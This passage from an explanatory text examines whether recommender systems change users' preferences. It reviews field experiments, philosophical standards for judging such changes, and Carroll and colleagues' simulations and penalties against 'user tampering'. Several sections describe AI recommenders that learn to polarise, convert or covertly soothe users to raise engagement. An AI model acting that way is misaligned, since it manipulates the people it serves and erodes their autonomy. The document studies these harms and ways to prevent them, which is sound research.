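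The drawback is that researchers can't learn anything until the treatment is over. So Google added a group, drawn afresh each day from people who otherwise always got A, that got B for just that day. Each day, researchers could compare this group with the people who had been getting B all along. Both groups saw B that day and differed only in what they had seen before, so researchers could track how the learned response grew.

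The response followed a simple curve. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. If h is the time it takes to get halfway, the effect after time t is

$$\Delta(t) = \Delta_\infty\,(1 - 2^{-t/h})$$

where the first factor on the right is the eventual effect. With a halfway time of 30 days, a one-week test would pick up 15% of the eventual change and a 90-day test 88%. As Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, point out, the effect observed during an experiment does not always predict the effect once users have adjusted. People who saw better advertisements became more willing to click, and people who saw worse ones became less willing. Google acted on the finding, cutting the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years.

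This is good evidence that a system's past choices can change how people respond to it later, but it is less clear that anyone's preferences changed. A person who stops clicking because the advertisements have been useless may have learned something about the advertisements and still want the same things as before. The measurements also relied on cookies, the identifiers that browsers store, so people who deleted their cookies dropped out. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the result, because the quality of the advertisements predicted the size and direction of the effect.

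Gauthier and colleagues made a similar comparison for exposure. At the end of the study, they recorded what all participants' chronological feeds contained, even for people who had been using the algorithm, so any differences had to come from the accounts people followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm had 9.0 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who weren't (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). The two groups had no such difference before the experiment. The earlier policy had therefore changed what people would see under a later one. It is harder to say whether it had changed what they wanted to see, since it takes no effort to keep following an account.

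On a personalised service, the same policy would also recommend different items to the two groups because their histories differ, as in the engagement tests described earlier. For the same reason, the late-night viewing that outlasted the Chinese bedtime campaign does not show how much the people themselves had changed. A follow-up on Nadia's service could avoid this problem by restoring every user state to its value before the trial, or by showing both groups identical slates that ignore their histories.

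Suppose that during such a trial one group chooses chess videos 35% of the time and the other 20%, and that when both groups are later shown identical slates, they choose chess 24% and 20% of the time. Then roughly 4 of the 15 points came from a change in the users and the other 11 from what the service was showing them. If the researchers repeated the slates a month later and the gap had closed, the change was temporary. They would have to use only a few slates, because every chess video in them is another chance for users to develop a taste for chess.

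### What null results leave open

The null results count against the claim that recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. If slanted recommendations did that, some sign of it should have appeared among nearly 9,000 viewers. The results also count against the hope that cutting like-minded content by a third would reduce partisan feeling within a few months. They do not show that recommendations have no effect.

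The most obvious gap in these experiments is that they could miss slow change. If people took a year to get halfway to a new attitude, a seven-week experiment would pick up only 9% of the eventual effect and a three-month experiment 16%. An eventual effect of half a standard deviation would be only about 0.08 after three months, below the 0.12 that Nyhan and colleagues could exclude. Boxell and colleagues estimated that affective polarization in the United States rose by 1.08 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or about 0.026 a year. Even if Facebook had caused all of that rise, three months would account for less than 0.01, which none of the Meta experiments could have detected. There is reason to doubt that Facebook did, because the rise began decades before social media, and from 1996 to 2012 polarization grew most in the groups least likely to use the internet.

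No political feed experiment described here lasted longer than three months, but longer experiments are feasible. Huang, Reiley and Riabov varied the number of audio advertisements on the music service Pandora for 21 months and found that people listened less the more advertisements they heard.

An average can also hide a large change in a minority of users. If one user in ten moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.10, which is again too small for Nyhan and colleagues to exclude. They looked for differences by ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy and earlier exposure, and found none that were significant. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences by age, education, political interest or use of YouTube. These checks make a large susceptible group less likely, provided that susceptibility correlates with something the surveys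 measured. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained singled out 2% of their simulated users, and a group that small would be almost impossible to detect in any of these experiments.

Political attitudes may also be a poor guide to tastes. Party loyalty is among the most stable things about a person, and people defend it, but they have no similar reason to resist a growing fondness for chess. In the X experiment, views on current events changed while partisanship did not, as one would expect if less entrenched opinions change more easily. A recommender's incentive to change a person also depends on how much more she will click after a given exposure, which a survey about gun control doesn't measure. Hohnhold and colleagues measured this for advertisements and found a clear effect.

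Finally, most experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's unchanged. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, writers may produce more of them, but those posts reach both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the groups misses the effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this objection to the Meta experiment on chronological feeds, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the supply of videos largely fixed. Friends and relatives whose feeds did not change may also keep telling a participant what she no longer sees online. Researchers could capture some of these wider effects by assigning whole regions to different policies, but they would have far fewer units to compare.

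### Long horizons and recurrent memory

None of these experiments compares a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one, or a recurrent recommender with one that keeps no running state. The feed experiments compared a platform's algorithm with a chronological feed or an altered ranking, so a difference in results could come from any part of the algorithm. Ie and colleagues randomly assigned YouTube users to long-horizon and myopic rankings, but they measured engagement rather than changes in users' tastes. The experiments on people therefore provide evidence about recommenders' influence, but very little about whether planning ahead adds to that influence, and none about whether a deployed system has learned to exploit it.

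The common-policy design could fill part of this gap. A platform would train two recommenders with the same network, data and reward, one with a discount factor of 0 and the other with a long horizon. It would randomly assign users to them for several months, then show everyone identical slates and collect ratings without displaying predictions. A second pair of recommenders without a running state would show whether memory matters. If tastes moved further under the long horizon, that would establish that planning increases influence on real people, but it would not by itself establish user tampering.

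Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ in the share of people who choose chess, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people, where p is the usual share and each person makes one choice. If 20% normally choose chess, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 25,600 people per group. If the recommender raised the share by ten points among 2% of users and left the rest alone, the average difference would be 0.2 points, and each group would need 640,000. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting fewer than 9,000 people to watch videos for half an hour, so only a platform could run a trial on that scale.

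## Which changes of preference are harmful?

Because engagement rewards give no value to a change of preference itself, a recommender can earn the same reward for changes that most people would judge very differently. Consider four people whose use of a service rises by the same amount over three months:

- A listener who used to play pop comes to love jazz after a music service keeps adding it to her playlists.
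- A political moderate adopts extreme views after a video service shows him more and more partisan videos.
- A viewer who used to watch for an hour each evening now feels a strong urge to continue and stays for three, though she wishes she didn't.
- A smoker who enjoyed videos about smoking loses interest in them after the service gradually replaces them with videos about running.

Judging these changes takes a standard other than engagement. The table applies five candidates.

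| A change is acceptable if... | Jazz | Extreme politics | Compulsive use | Less smoking content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it leaves the person's initial preferences intact | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| the person would have changed in much the same way without the system | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Passes if he was already losing interest |
| the person endorses it on reflection | Passes | Depends on whether he is asked before or after | Fails | Passes if he wants to quit |
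| it involved no hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Passes if the service was simply offering music she might like | Fails if the service secretly exploited his anger | Depends on whether she knows what keeps her watching | Fails if the service concealed its aim |
| it leaves the person better off | Passes | Unclear, and others may suffer | Fails | Passes |

### Keeping tastes as they were

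Requiring a recommender to preserve users' initial preferences would stop a platform from changing them to suit itself, but it would also treat a new love of jazz like a conversion to extremism. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object to a definition that counts any significant change of preference as manipulation. They note that people also change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good, as when a news service keeps someone informed.

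The standard can also trap people in the preferences they start with. In their 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues return to Bob, the user whom conspiracy videos turn into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and it judges everything by them, it will keep showing him conspiracy videos and try to win him back if he loses interest. It would do the same to the smoker. Measuring preferences again every few months may not help, because Bob would still be watching conspiracy videos and would give the same answers.

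Judging every outcome by a user's initial preferences does not guarantee that those preferences last. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. A system that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he becomes.

A defender can reply that fidelity should be a default that people can waive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that someone could ask a recommender to influence her to learn more mathematics. The smoker could likewise ask for help losing interest in cigarettes. This is a good reply, but it gives authority to people's wishes about how to change, which philosophers call meta-preferences, rather than to their initial tastes.

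Another approach is to compare how people's preferences change with how they would have changed without the system. This allows for changes caused by boredom, age and the influence of friends, and in 2022 Carroll and colleagues used a version of the idea to define a computable measure of "safe shifts". But it is hard to say what "without the system" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's service or no platform at all. If the moderate's friends post partisan videos all day, a chronological feed might make him extreme too. What would happen without the system may also be bad, since a smoker whom nobody influences may go on smoking.

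The comparison is still useful for assigning responsibility. If the moderate would have moved halfway to the extreme anyway, the recommender is responsible only for the other half, though the comparison does not show whether that half was harmful.

### Approval that the system produced

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) offers an account of authenticity that supports the endorsement standard. The account builds on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people have and the desires they want to have. The compulsive viewer wants another video but does not want to want it, so she acts against a desire that she would identify with on reflection. Brown calls agreement between the two kinds of desire volitional alignment.

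Many people appear to lack it. Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. With no reward for doing so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

Clicks and viewing time do not reveal such conflicts. Brown imagines someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, hated it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or looked up because his spouse was talking. A recommender that records only the twelve seconds will respond the same way in all four cases.

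The main objection is that influence can also produce the endorsement. The moderate who has become an extremist will probably say he now sees the world clearly. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up truly content with her diet, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

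One reply is to ask people about a change both before and after it happens. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and that platforms could later ask users whether they approve of a change. This would classify the moderate's conversion as harmful if he had said in advance that he did not want it. But it could also classify a change of mind as harmful when someone had met a better argument, since he too might have objected beforehand.

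Another reply is to count only the approval people would give if they were calm and fully informed, including about how the change came about. The extremist might reconsider if he learned that the service chose his videos because anger kept him watching. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach these conditions in practice. Disapproval is therefore better evidence than approval. The viewer's regret about her three hours, if it persists after months of influence, counts strongly against the change, whereas the convert's satisfaction could be a product of that influence.

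### When there is no earlier preference to protect

These standards assume that people had preferences before the recommender affected them. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often construct preferences when they choose or answer a question. Brown's example is a frustrated lawyer who starts wanting to become a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. If the pop listener had never considered jazz, she may have had no opinion of it for the service to respect or override.

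Preferences can look constructed when they are not. In the model by Della Lena and colleagues, consumers have fixed tastes but must discover them, and their evaluations can shift and contradict each other just because they experience goods in combination. The model also shows how a provider could harm people without changing their tastes. Suppose a listener thinks a pop song is worth 4 to her and a jazz song 2, when the true values are the other way round. If every playlist pairs one of each, she expects 6 and on average gets 6. Nothing surprises her, so she never learns that she prefers jazz. A jazz song by itself would give her 4 when she expected 2, and she would start to correct her mistake.

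A provider has to know both her true tastes and her mistaken estimates to design such a playlist deliberately. Still, the example shows that any standard based only on changes in preference will miss some harms. Keeping someone ignorant of what she would love can leave her worse off even if her preferences don't change.

Brown argues that even when people do construct their preferences, they need to understand themselves to construct ones that suit them. Recommendations can help with this. The BBC journalist Ellie House came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. But recommendations can also mislead. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim to whom a service shows a stream of conservative religious content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like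 a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives.

House and Farah both drew conclusions about themselves from their feeds, but Farah's conclusion rested on a false belief about why she was seeing the content. So even when there is no earlier preference to protect, we can ask whether a person formed the new one with accurate information. The constructed-preference view also fits some cases better than others. The listener may have had no opinion of jazz, but the viewer's wish to go to bed and a smoker's wish to quit are often firm long before they use a recommender.

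### Influence that people cannot see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) looks at how a change happens. It defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, typically by exploiting weaknesses in how they think or feel. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's judgement, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but in both cases the person knows what is going on. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that the deeper harm of online manipulation is the damage it does to personal autonomy.

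Two of their examples show that this standard does not depend on whether the influence is good for the person. In one, friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. She can see what they are doing, so it is not manipulation. In the other, friends who know that someone worries about gaining weight secretly arrange for her to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and she decides not to drink. The friends have manipulated her, even though she would agree that the decision was better. A service that covertly steered the smoker away from cigarettes would also be manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can sometimes be justified, but hold that it still does real harm, which the benefits must outweigh.

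This definition need not condemn every recommender, even though hardly anyone knows why a particular song appears in a playlist. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers don't need to understand the psychology behind the pictures, because they can correctly assume that health officials want to discourage smoking. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead.

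By the same reasoning, the jazz playlist is acceptable if the listener assumes that the service picks songs she might like, and it does. It would be manipulative if the service were secretly promoting jazz because jazz cost less to license. User tampering also undermines users' ordinary assumption that a recommender looks for what suits them, since a tampering system works to change them so that they click more.

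A stronger objection is that influence can be wrong without being hidden. The compulsive viewer may know that autoplay and a well-chosen next video keep her up at night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes charm and guilt trips among the tactics of a would-be manipulator, and people often notice both. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who notices a guilt trip and gives in has been either coerced or moved by bad reasons. This keeps their definition consistent, but it means a platform could harm the viewer without manipulating her. For cases like hers, endorsement and welfare are better standards. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) similarly treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that is sometimes counterproductive.

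### Can a trained policy intend to manipulate?

Susser and colleagues add that someone must have intended the influence to be hidden. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that Robert Noggle's leading account also requires intentional influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite Marcia Baron's less demanding view that a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. The EU's rules on manipulative AI, described earlier, do not require a company to have intended the harm.

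If a definition of manipulation leaves out intent altogether, it can include harmful influence that happens by chance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider a system that is trying out actions at random and once happens to influence someone in a covert and harmful way that training would reward. Calling this manipulation seems too strict, because the system does not do it consistently. They propose that a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. Franklin and colleagues adopt this definition because it distinguishes a systematic pattern from chance without requiring the system to think as people do.

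The simulated recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans, which gained clicks by first showing partisans a run of articles they disliked, is a good test. Ashton, a co-author of *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, has proposed a definition based on criminal law with four conditions:

1. The system could have acted otherwise.
2. It can observe whether the result occurs.
3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
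4. The result benefits it.

The recommender could have shown other articles, and polarisation earned it more reward, but it could observe polarisation only indirectly, through clicks. Foresight is the hardest condition to establish. The recommender had learned how much reward tends to follow each choice in each situation, but its table of values did not represent users' opinions. It could predict clicks but not the polarisation that produced them, which only the researchers could observe directly. On a strict reading, therefore, it did not intend to polarise anyone.

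The answer is different under the looser definition. If the recommender stopped showing the run of unpopular articles when retrained with users whose opinions never change, the best explanation of its original behaviour would be that polarising users increased its reward. That would be a systematic pattern directed at an outcome, and it seems reasonable to call it intent when deciding which systems to worry about. Calling it intent would not imply that the system has a mind or deserves blame. Carroll, Chan and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe.

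Responsibility can also rest on people's intentions or on foreseeable effects. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to a system based on what its designers or users intend, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable, but concedes that this is harder when a deep-learning system acts independently of its designers. Susser and colleagues similarly define a manipulative practice as a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company that found its recommender was polarising people for clicks and kept running it could hardly avoid responsibility by saying that the software had no intentions.

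### Whether people end up better off

The most direct standard is how a change affects people's lives. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it. The viewer loses two hours a night, probably some of it sleep. The smoker gains if he smokes less, although losing interest in the videos doesn't guarantee that. The listener has found something new to enjoy.

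It is hard to judge a change by how well the user's life goes, because people disagree about what makes a life go well. If it means getting what one wants, we still have to decide whether to count the user's wants from before or after the change. If it means something else, someone has to decide what is good for the user, and a platform that profits from her attention is a poor choice to make that decision.

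Some changes, including the viewer's, can be judged without settling the philosophical question, because they affect sleep, health or money, which are valuable on almost any view of a good life. The standard is also clearer if people have fixed tastes but are mistaken about them, as in Della Lena and colleagues' model, because outcomes can then be judged by people's true tastes. When the model is applied to a monopolist, these mistakes affect prices, which only moves money between the buyer and the seller. But they also lead the seller to supply the wrong mix of goods, which reduces total welfare and can leave both sides worse off.

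Another limit is that all five standards, in their usual form, concern only the user. They would therefore miss much of what is wrong with the extremist's change. He may be happier than before, with new friends and a sense of purpose, while the people he now despises are worse off.

### No objective gets every case right

To build any of this into a recommender, designers have to turn it into something training can maximise. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a different reward function in each cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The same recommendation can then get different ratings from the same person at different times, and the designer must decide which ratings to add up:

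$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \theta = \theta_0,\ \theta_t \text{ or } \theta_H$$

Here θ₀ is the person before the interaction, θₜ the person at each step, and θ_H the person at the end. Bob rates each conspiracy video at −100 before his conversion and +100 after it. Ten steps of only conspiracy videos therefore score −1,000 by his ratings at θ₀, +800 by his ratings at each θₜ, and +1,000 by his ratings at θ_H. Leaving him alone is better by the first measure and worse by the other two. The mathematics of maximising reward does not determine which total is right.

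Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob if the horizon is longer than two steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences, or makes the reluctant poet miserable |
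| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Still pushes the poet into a life he will dislike |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Chooses clickbait and gives up useful planning |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person that the designer selects | The designer must know which version is right |
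| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every version the person could become | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

The last objective, the paper's own proposal, allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. From the allowed policies, the system picks one that no other can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to the videos. It would also rule out the jazz playlist if the listener at first enjoyed jazz a little less than pop, because her original self would rate the playlist below her usual music.

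A more sophisticated formula would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she would object. Her ratings, and the way they change, are mathematically identical to Bob's. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no general rule based only on the ratings can get both cases right. It would be wrong about Diana if it favored her original preferences, and about Bob if it favored his changed ones.

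The two cases plainly differ, which suggests that the ratings leave something out. Carroll and colleagues agree that a complete description might separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant from real people. Asking for stronger ratings would not resolve the conflict either, because Bob's original self could rate the videos −10,000 to make sure they were blocked, and his converted self could rate them +10,000.

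They conclude that designers must either be very cautious or make explicit judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They do not consider this hopeless, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose preferences count, partly by treating different parts of life differently. A platform could do the same by letting musical tastes develop freely, asking users in advance how much time they want to spend, and ensuring that the recommender is not rewarded for changing their politics. Each rule involves a value judgement, but users and regulators could read and dispute it.

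## How can unwanted changes be predicted and prevented?

A rule that a recommender must not change its users' politics is useful only if the platform can tell whether a new policy would break it. The platform can't tell this from engagement figures, and a trial that measures it directly takes months and exposes real people to the policy. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating the change in advance. They train a model of users on old logs, let the new policy make recommendations to the model, and track how the simulated users' tastes change. The same model can then help train a policy that is penalized for moving users' tastes outside a trusted range.

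### Inferring tastes from slates and choices

Logs record the slates people saw and the items they picked, but not their preferences. To connect the two, Carroll and colleagues use a choice model, which is a rule that gives the probability of each pick for a person with known preferences. Theirs is a version of a standard rule from economics, the conditional logit:

$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P_s(x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u}$$

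Here u is a vector for the user's current preferences, x is a vector for an item, and their product is the engagement she gets from it. P_s(x) is the share of the slate made up of items of that kind. The number β sets how consistently she picks what she likes best. If β is 0, her preferences have no effect on her picks.

Training repeats four steps:

1. A network reads a user's slates and picks up to some point in her history.
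2. It outputs a belief about her preferences at the next step, in the form of a probability for each possible taste.
3. The choice model combines this belief with the next slate to predict her pick.
4. The training procedure compares the prediction with her actual pick and adjusts the network to make that pick more probable.

In symbols, the prediction is

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_u P(x_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},u)\,P(u\mid \text{history})$$

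Suppose Nadia is equally likely to be a chess fan or a cooking fan, and every slate has one video of each kind. Her favourite topic gives her an engagement of 1 and the other gives 0. With β = 2, a chess fan picks chess 88% of the time. If Nadia picks chess once, the probability that she is a chess fan rises from 50% to 88%. If her taste stays the same, the chance that she picks chess again is 79%.

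The network gets no data on users' actual preferences, so it learns whichever estimates of them best predict users' picks. If people who see ten chess lessons in a row then pick chess more often, a network that shifts its estimate towards chess after such a run will predict better than one that doesn't. The network can therefore learn how slates change tastes without its designers specifying how tastes change. Carroll and colleagues used a small transformer, but a recurrent network would also work.

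The choice model has to be an assumption because the same picks can fit different preferences. With β = 0.5, a chess fan would pick chess only 62% of the time, so Nadia's single pick would raise the probability that she is a fan to just 62%. More picks from the same two videos would not establish whether she is a fan. Someone who picks chess 62% of the time could be a devoted fan who chooses haphazardly (β = 0.5), or someone who chooses carefully (β = 2) and likes chess only a little more than cooking, at 0.82 to 0.57. Similarly, if Nadia starts picking chess more often, her taste may have shifted or she may be choosing more carefully.

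Some algorithms estimate preferences and the choice rule together, but Carroll and colleagues rejected them because they assume simpler patterns of change and a known number of hidden variables. Their own method assumes only the choice rule, which is a weaker assumption than in earlier simulations, where the entire rule by which preferences change was assumed. The method still worked with a moderately wrong choice model. Wrong models predicted users' picks less accurately, so a platform could compare several candidate models by their accuracy. However, two different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same picks, and this comparison cannot distinguish them.

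### Simulating a recommender before its release

Once trained, the network can stand in for users. To forecast what a new policy would do to Nadia, a program starts from her real history and repeats this loop:

1. The network estimates her current preferences.
2. The new policy chooses a slate.
3. The program draws a pick at random, using the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the pick to her history.

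Each run of the loop is a rollout, which represents one possible future. Averaging many rollouts gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each later step. Forecasts for thousands of users would show whether the policy tends to draw people towards the same taste.

Earlier recommenders have already influenced Nadia's real history. To estimate what her preferences would have become under a different policy from the start, Carroll and colleagues trained two more networks. One infers her initial preferences from her later picks, and the other simulates how those preferences would have changed under the different policy. The resulting estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

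In one test, the method forecast how the tastes of 1,000 simulated users would drift under random recommendations, and the forecast resembled the actual drift. The test was fairly easy because half of the training histories came from a policy that used the random recommender's slate 80% of the time. A platform most needs forecasts for policies unlike any it has tried, but its logs contain the least evidence about those policies.

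Language models can also simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films, and rated 500 randomly chosen films along the way. After about 20 pages, they tended to rate action and horror more highly and most other genres lower. Psychologists have documented this exposure effect in people, but a language model may reproduce it because its training data describes it. Even if the direction is right, the simulation may not predict the size of the effect in real viewers.

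### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a harmful change. They name some "safe shifts", which are changes they are willing to trust, and treat a large departure from them as a reason to investigate. They use two baselines:

- **Initial preferences.** The user keeps the tastes she had at the start.
- **Natural preference shifts.** Her tastes change as they would if the service recommended items at random.

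Ideally, the natural baseline would describe a person who could see the whole catalogue and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so random recommendations serve as an approximation.

The distance from a baseline is the engagement the user gets from her picks, minus what she would have got from the same picks with the baseline's preferences:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

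The penalised objective is total engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Since each distance contains current engagement, the terms combine, after rescaling, into a weighted sum:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t + w_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + w_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{random}}\right]$$

Each pick gets three scores, one based on the user's current tastes, one on her initial tastes and one on the tastes she would have had if recommendations had been random. The experiments gave all three equal weight.

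For example, suppose tastes and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. A user's taste starts at 130° and would drift to 80°, the natural baseline, under random recommendations. If a policy moves her taste to 270° and recommends an item that matches it, the item scores 1 by her present taste, −0.77 by her initial taste and −0.98 by the baseline, for a total of −0.75. If the policy keeps her taste at 130° and recommends an item that matches it, the scores are 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64.

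This measure can miss a change. Suppose the user's taste moves from 130° to 70° while she picks items at 100°. Those items are 30° from both tastes, so her measured distance from her initial preferences is zero even though her taste has moved by 60°.

### The experiment on a circle of tastes

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on artificial users of this kind so they could compare its estimates with the users' true preferences. The users' preferences started near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. At each step, a user tended to adopt tastes that would let her enjoy the content she expected to see, and she expected future slates to resemble the current one. A recommender could therefore shift her preferences by filling its slates with one kind of content.

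Users chose more consistently when their tastes were near 80° or 270°, where β peaked at 1 and 4 respectively. Consistent choices bring more engagement, so these two points acted as attractors. The point with the higher engagement, 270°, was 140° away from where the typical user started.

The researchers used 10,000 ten-step histories for the user model, holding back a quarter of them to check it. The policies were recurrent and chose among six kinds of slate. In the main comparison, the researchers trained the policies directly on the simulated users and calculated the scores from the true rules for how their preferences change. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

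| Policy | Engagement, by present tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon policy earned the most engagement, but it moved users' tastes much further than the myopic policy did and gathered them in one small region of the circle. Under the penalised long-horizon policy, tastes still changed but stayed closer to both baselines. The users' picks were worth 6.21 by their initial tastes and 5.28 by their present ones, and these numbers would be equal if nobody's taste had changed.

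The loss of engagement was about 8% relative to the myopic policy and 30% relative to the ordinary long-horizon policy. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though few platforms would describe a 30% loss that way.

The penalised policy's high sum is weak evidence in its favour because, unlike the unpenalised policies, it was trained to maximise that sum. The change in users' tastes is better evidence. It shows that the penalty did what its designers intended, though people may disagree about whether staying near these baselines is good for users.

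A platform would not know exactly how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained policies inside the learned user model and then tested them on the original simulated users. The penalised long-horizon policy scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the method still worked. The learned model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which is nearly right for the penalised policy but more than twice the true score for the unpenalised one. A platform that used these estimates only to compare the two policies would have chosen correctly, but one that approved any policy with an estimated score above 7 would have released a policy that changed users' preferences a lot.

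### What the penalty can and cannot prevent

Random recommendations also change users' preferences, so they are not a neutral baseline. In the experiment, they moved users towards the attractor at 80°. On a real service, a random feed reflects the catalogue. If half the videos are celebrity gossip, the "natural" Nadia has spent months on a feed that is half gossip, and the penalty favours videos that this version of her would enjoy. In the model by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, random recommendations could push users to extremes.

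The experiment also doesn't show how often a platform would need the penalty. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to change users, and they acknowledge that real services may differ. Real preferences may also depend on beliefs about the world, and a model would need much more varied data to capture those.

Where the incentive is real, the penalty offsets it but may not remove it. The invented user from earlier clicks topic A half the time and topic B 30% of the time, and each showing of B raises its click rate by ten percentage points, up to 80%. If the penalty makes each showing earn the click rate under her present taste plus the rate under her initial taste, topic A earns 1.0 per showing, while topic B earns 0.6 at first and 1.1 once her liking for it has peaked. Always showing B then overtakes always showing A in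 total reward after 15 steps, compared with five steps without the penalty.

If the initial taste had a weight of 1.5 or more, B would never overtake. But the necessary weight depends on how much people could come to like B, which a platform can't know for a topic it has never promoted. A heavy weight also rewards the recommender for keeping people's tastes from changing. Carroll and colleagues also want to avoid this, and they combine several terms partly so that they don't rely on any one of them.

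*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting preference change instead of penalizing it. Under its principle of "bounded influence", a policy may move expected preferences only so far from where a baseline policy would have taken them, and only so fast, no matter how much engagement a larger or faster change would bring. If the invented user's click rate on B could rise by at most 20 points, it would stop at 50%, level with A, and promoting B would never yield more clicks than showing A. The platform would still need a forecast and a baseline, and according to the proposal, the right baseline depends on people's culture and stage of development.

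Other remedies include shortening the horizon, changing what counts as reward, giving users more control and checking for changes after release. The table compares them with the penalty.

| Remedy | Effect on the incentive to change users | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on forecast shifts | Offsets it | Simulation | Lost engagement; needs a model of users |
| One-step horizon | Removes it, unless long-run reward gets in another way | Simulation | Favours clickbait |
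| Path-specific objective | Removes it | Simulation | Needs a model of users and a decision about what to protect |
| Survey rewards | Leave it in place under a long horizon | Large live tests of ratings and use | Few people answer; answers can reflect changed tastes |
| User controls | Leave it in place | Small studies | Users' time and attention |
| Monitoring after release | Leaves it in place | Field experiments | The change happens before anyone detects it |

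### Shorter horizons

Setting the discount factor to 0 is the simplest remedy, because it removes the reward for planning and requires no model of users. But the myopic policy in the circle experiment still shifted users' preferences, and myopic recommenders also favour clickbait.

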